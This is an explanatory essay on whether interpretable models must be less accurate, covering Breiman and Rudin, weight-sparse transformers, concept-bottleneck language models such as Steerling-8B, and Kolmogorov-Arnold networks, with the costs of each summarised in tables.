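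Some target functions have no short description in any form. To predict the word after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", a model has to store the answer somewhere. Ordinary text depends on a vast number of such facts, so an accurate language model can't be short. At best, it could be like an encyclopedia, which is too long to memorize but lets people look up and check any part.

### Breiman and Rudin

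The statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. His main example was his own method, the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. In recognising printed letters, a single tree was wrong 12.4 per cent of the time and a forest 3.4 per cent. For diabetes, the error rates were much closer, at 25.3 and 24.2 per cent. Breiman thought that people who chose the forest could still understand the data, because a more accurate model gives more reliable information about how the data arise, and one can extract that information afterwards.

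In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful and the data are structured and carefully prepared. One of her examples is a model that predicts a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use.

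Rudin also argued more generally that if many different models are almost equally accurate on the same data, there is a good chance that one of them is simple. Breiman had pointed out this multiplicity of good models in the same 2001 article, but he saw it as a reason to distrust any explanation based on just one of them.

Rudin's evidence has limited relevance to language. Age and number of offences are informative on their own, whereas a single token rarely settles what comes next. New arrests are also hard to predict from the available records, so simple and complex models soon reach the same limit of accuracy. With text, models can grow much larger before they stop improving. According to the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, limited size adds about 0.77 to the loss of a model with 100 million parameters, but only 0.08 to that of a model with 70 billion. A larger model need not be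 less readable, but a model small enough to read in full would be far less accurate. A large set of equally good models doesn't necessarily include a readable one either, since the 100 fine-tuned BERTs had almost the same test scores and were all black boxes.

Her wider point, that complex models can also be built to be interpretable, is still unsettled for language models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that models built this way typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups the designs for language models by five principles. Researchers have begun to measure the drawbacks of models based on two of these principles, sparsity and alignment with human concepts.

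### Transformers with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, every unit in a layer can use every number it receives, so training can easily spread one concept over many units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made this difficult by training transformers at OpenAI with nearly all weights set to zero. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

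The training text was Python code, with a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens. Gao and colleagues also gave the network a small bigram model, a table anyone can read with a score for every pair of tokens, so that the few remaining weights did not have to store how often one token follows another.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right choice. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on its task collapsed.

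One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive at any opening quotation mark. The second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the string, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are not used for this task.

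Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit answers correctly. But if a nested list runs to 40 tokens, two open brackets give an average of only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the circuit treats the list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. Their result is better evidence than a plausible description of the circuit, because the prediction could have been wrong. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

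These are favourable cases, since the researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. One reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. Better software could reduce the computing needed, but Gao and colleagues do not expect these networks ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

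With a fixed number of nonzero weights, a wider model was more accurate and easier to read. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a limit. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3 and search them for patterns that larger models share. They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, translating between the two models' activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model favoured the other mark.

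### Checking the weights one at a time

A small circuit for one task doesn't show what its weights do in other texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this independently in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked another language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

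They then checked the rule both where it applied and where it did not. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss just 0.0002 above normal, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply should leave most of the increase in place. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75 per cent of the effect and the remaining positions for at most 25 per cent. It also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, to exclude empty rules.

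| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of children's stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover samples of the nonzero weights in the feedforward layers. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Between them, sparsity raised the share of explained weights about sixfold. Even so, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had no reliable short rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The drop between the two columns shows how easily a description can fit only the examples used to find it.

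### Concepts before the output

A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people have named, such as "wing colour" for photographs of birds, and then computes its answer from those estimates. If the last step is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each concept contributed. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to classifying and generating text. But no list of concepts covers everything in a text, so a model that writes freely needs a way to use information outside the list.

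Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) announced a much larger model of this kind, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how Guide Labs built it. The company extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and trained a separate model to label more than a trillion tokens with these concepts. Steerling-8B learns to predict the labels while it learns to predict text. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can write several at once.

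The concepts come between the transformer and the output table. There, the model represents each position as a sum of vectors. If aᵢ is the activation of concept i, kᵢ is the vector for that concept, and w is the output vector for a possible token, then

score = a₁(k₁·w) + a₂(k₂·w) + … + (unlabelled part)·w

In a made-up example, the token "aspirin" has a score of 6, of which 4 comes from the concept "medicine" and 2 from the unlabelled part. Setting "medicine" to zero would lower the score to exactly 2. An ordinary transformer does not break its scores down into named concepts in this way.

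However, the breakdown covers only the last step. The transformer that computes the activations is still a black box, and the concept layer contains just 4 per cent of the model's parameters. The unlabelled part also contributes to the score, so Guide Labs overstates the layer's role in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* when it describes the layer as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. A label may also fail to describe what its activation represents. In *simulus shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simulus raises the related worry that training a model to match the labels could make it look interpretable even if the named concepts do not drive its output.

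Masking also helps show which words in a prompt mattered, since one can hide a word and see how the answer changes. For many models, a prompt with a gap is unlike anything in training, so the change may come from the gap itself rather than the loss of the word. The test is more meaningful for Steerling-8B because it was trained on masked tokens throughout.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold, to measure how much the layer reduces performance. They report a small reduction that did not grow with scale, in both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models. Their measures of interpretability improved with scale, though these partly reflect agreement with labels that their own system produced. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar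 size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Shorter training could explain the whole gap, so this comparison doesn't show how much readability lowers the scores.

### An outside test of the concepts

If the named concepts control the output, changing them should correct mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 messages and case descriptions from patients. Doctors had judged that 144 of them involved a hazard. Steerling-8B recognised 51 of these hazards, while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, recognised 65 and raised fewer false alarms. The two models had different training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance either.

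The researchers then picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between hazards that Steerling-8B had recognised and those it had missed, and set them to new values. Among the 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor, the best of the five fixed settings corrected 17 of the 85 that the model had missed but lost 25 of the 47 it had recognised. Oddly, this setting turned the 20 concepts off. Turning off random concepts instead corrected 26 and lost 29, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. The intervention seems to have disrupted the model more than it corrected it.

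A simpler method worked better on Qwen. Basu and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's activations for hazards it recognised and hazards it missed, then added a multiple of that difference to its activations while it wrote its answer. With the largest multiple, Qwen caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed and lost 4 of the 65 it had recognised.

The test disadvantages Steerling-8B in some ways. The researchers chose concepts by their statistics instead of their names, and a program judged each answer by searching for certain words, such as words for emergencies. Basu and colleagues also describe the 33,000 concepts as medical, whereas Madsen and colleagues drew them from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. Guide Labs' method may work better for changing the topic or tone of a text than for improving a medical judgement. But in this case, a readable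 list of concepts did not let users correct the model's decisions.

### Networks made of curves

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks take their name from a theorem of the 1950s. Kolmogorov and Arnold proved that one can write every continuous function of n inputs between 0 and 1 exactly, using only addition and continuous functions of one variable:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( φ_{q,1}(x₁) + … + φ_{q,n}(xₙ) )

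where q runs from 0 to 2n. Multiplication is an easy example, because xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²). People can plot a function of one variable, which makes the formula look ideal for readable models. But the functions that the theorem supplies can be so jagged that a plot explains nothing.

In *KAN* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore trained networks with a smooth adjustable curve on every connection, and allowed more layers than the theorem uses. They used one in knot theory to predict a property of a knot, called its signature, from 17 other measurements. It had about 200 parameters and was right 81.6 per cent of the time, while an earlier ordinary network with about 300,000 was right 78 per cent of the time. The curves also showed which few measurements mattered. On small scientific problems like this, a network can be readable without being less accurate.

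The evidence on language is less encouraging. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared Kolmogorov-Arnold networks with ordinary ones that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. The ordinary networks did better at classifying text, images and sound, and the Kolmogorov-Arnold networks did better only at representing formulas. Classifying text is also much easier than predicting it. In a language model, each curve's input would be one entry in a token's vector. Such an entry usually has no meaning of its own, so the curve's horizontal axis would have no meaningful label.

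The table lists the costs of the three designs. A dash means that nobody outside the development team seems to have measured that cost in a matched comparison.

| Design | Size | What people can read | Cost, measured by the developers | Cost, measured by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for simple choices in Python, and when about 15% of the nonzero weights matter | 100 to 1,000 times the computing for comparable ability | – |
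| Concept bottleneck (Steerling-8B) | 8.4 billion parameters | How much each named concept adds to a token's score | A small penalty that does not grow with scale | – |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | About 200 parameters for the knot problem | The curve on each connection | No loss of accuracy on the knot problem | Lower accuracy in classifying text, at equal size or computing |
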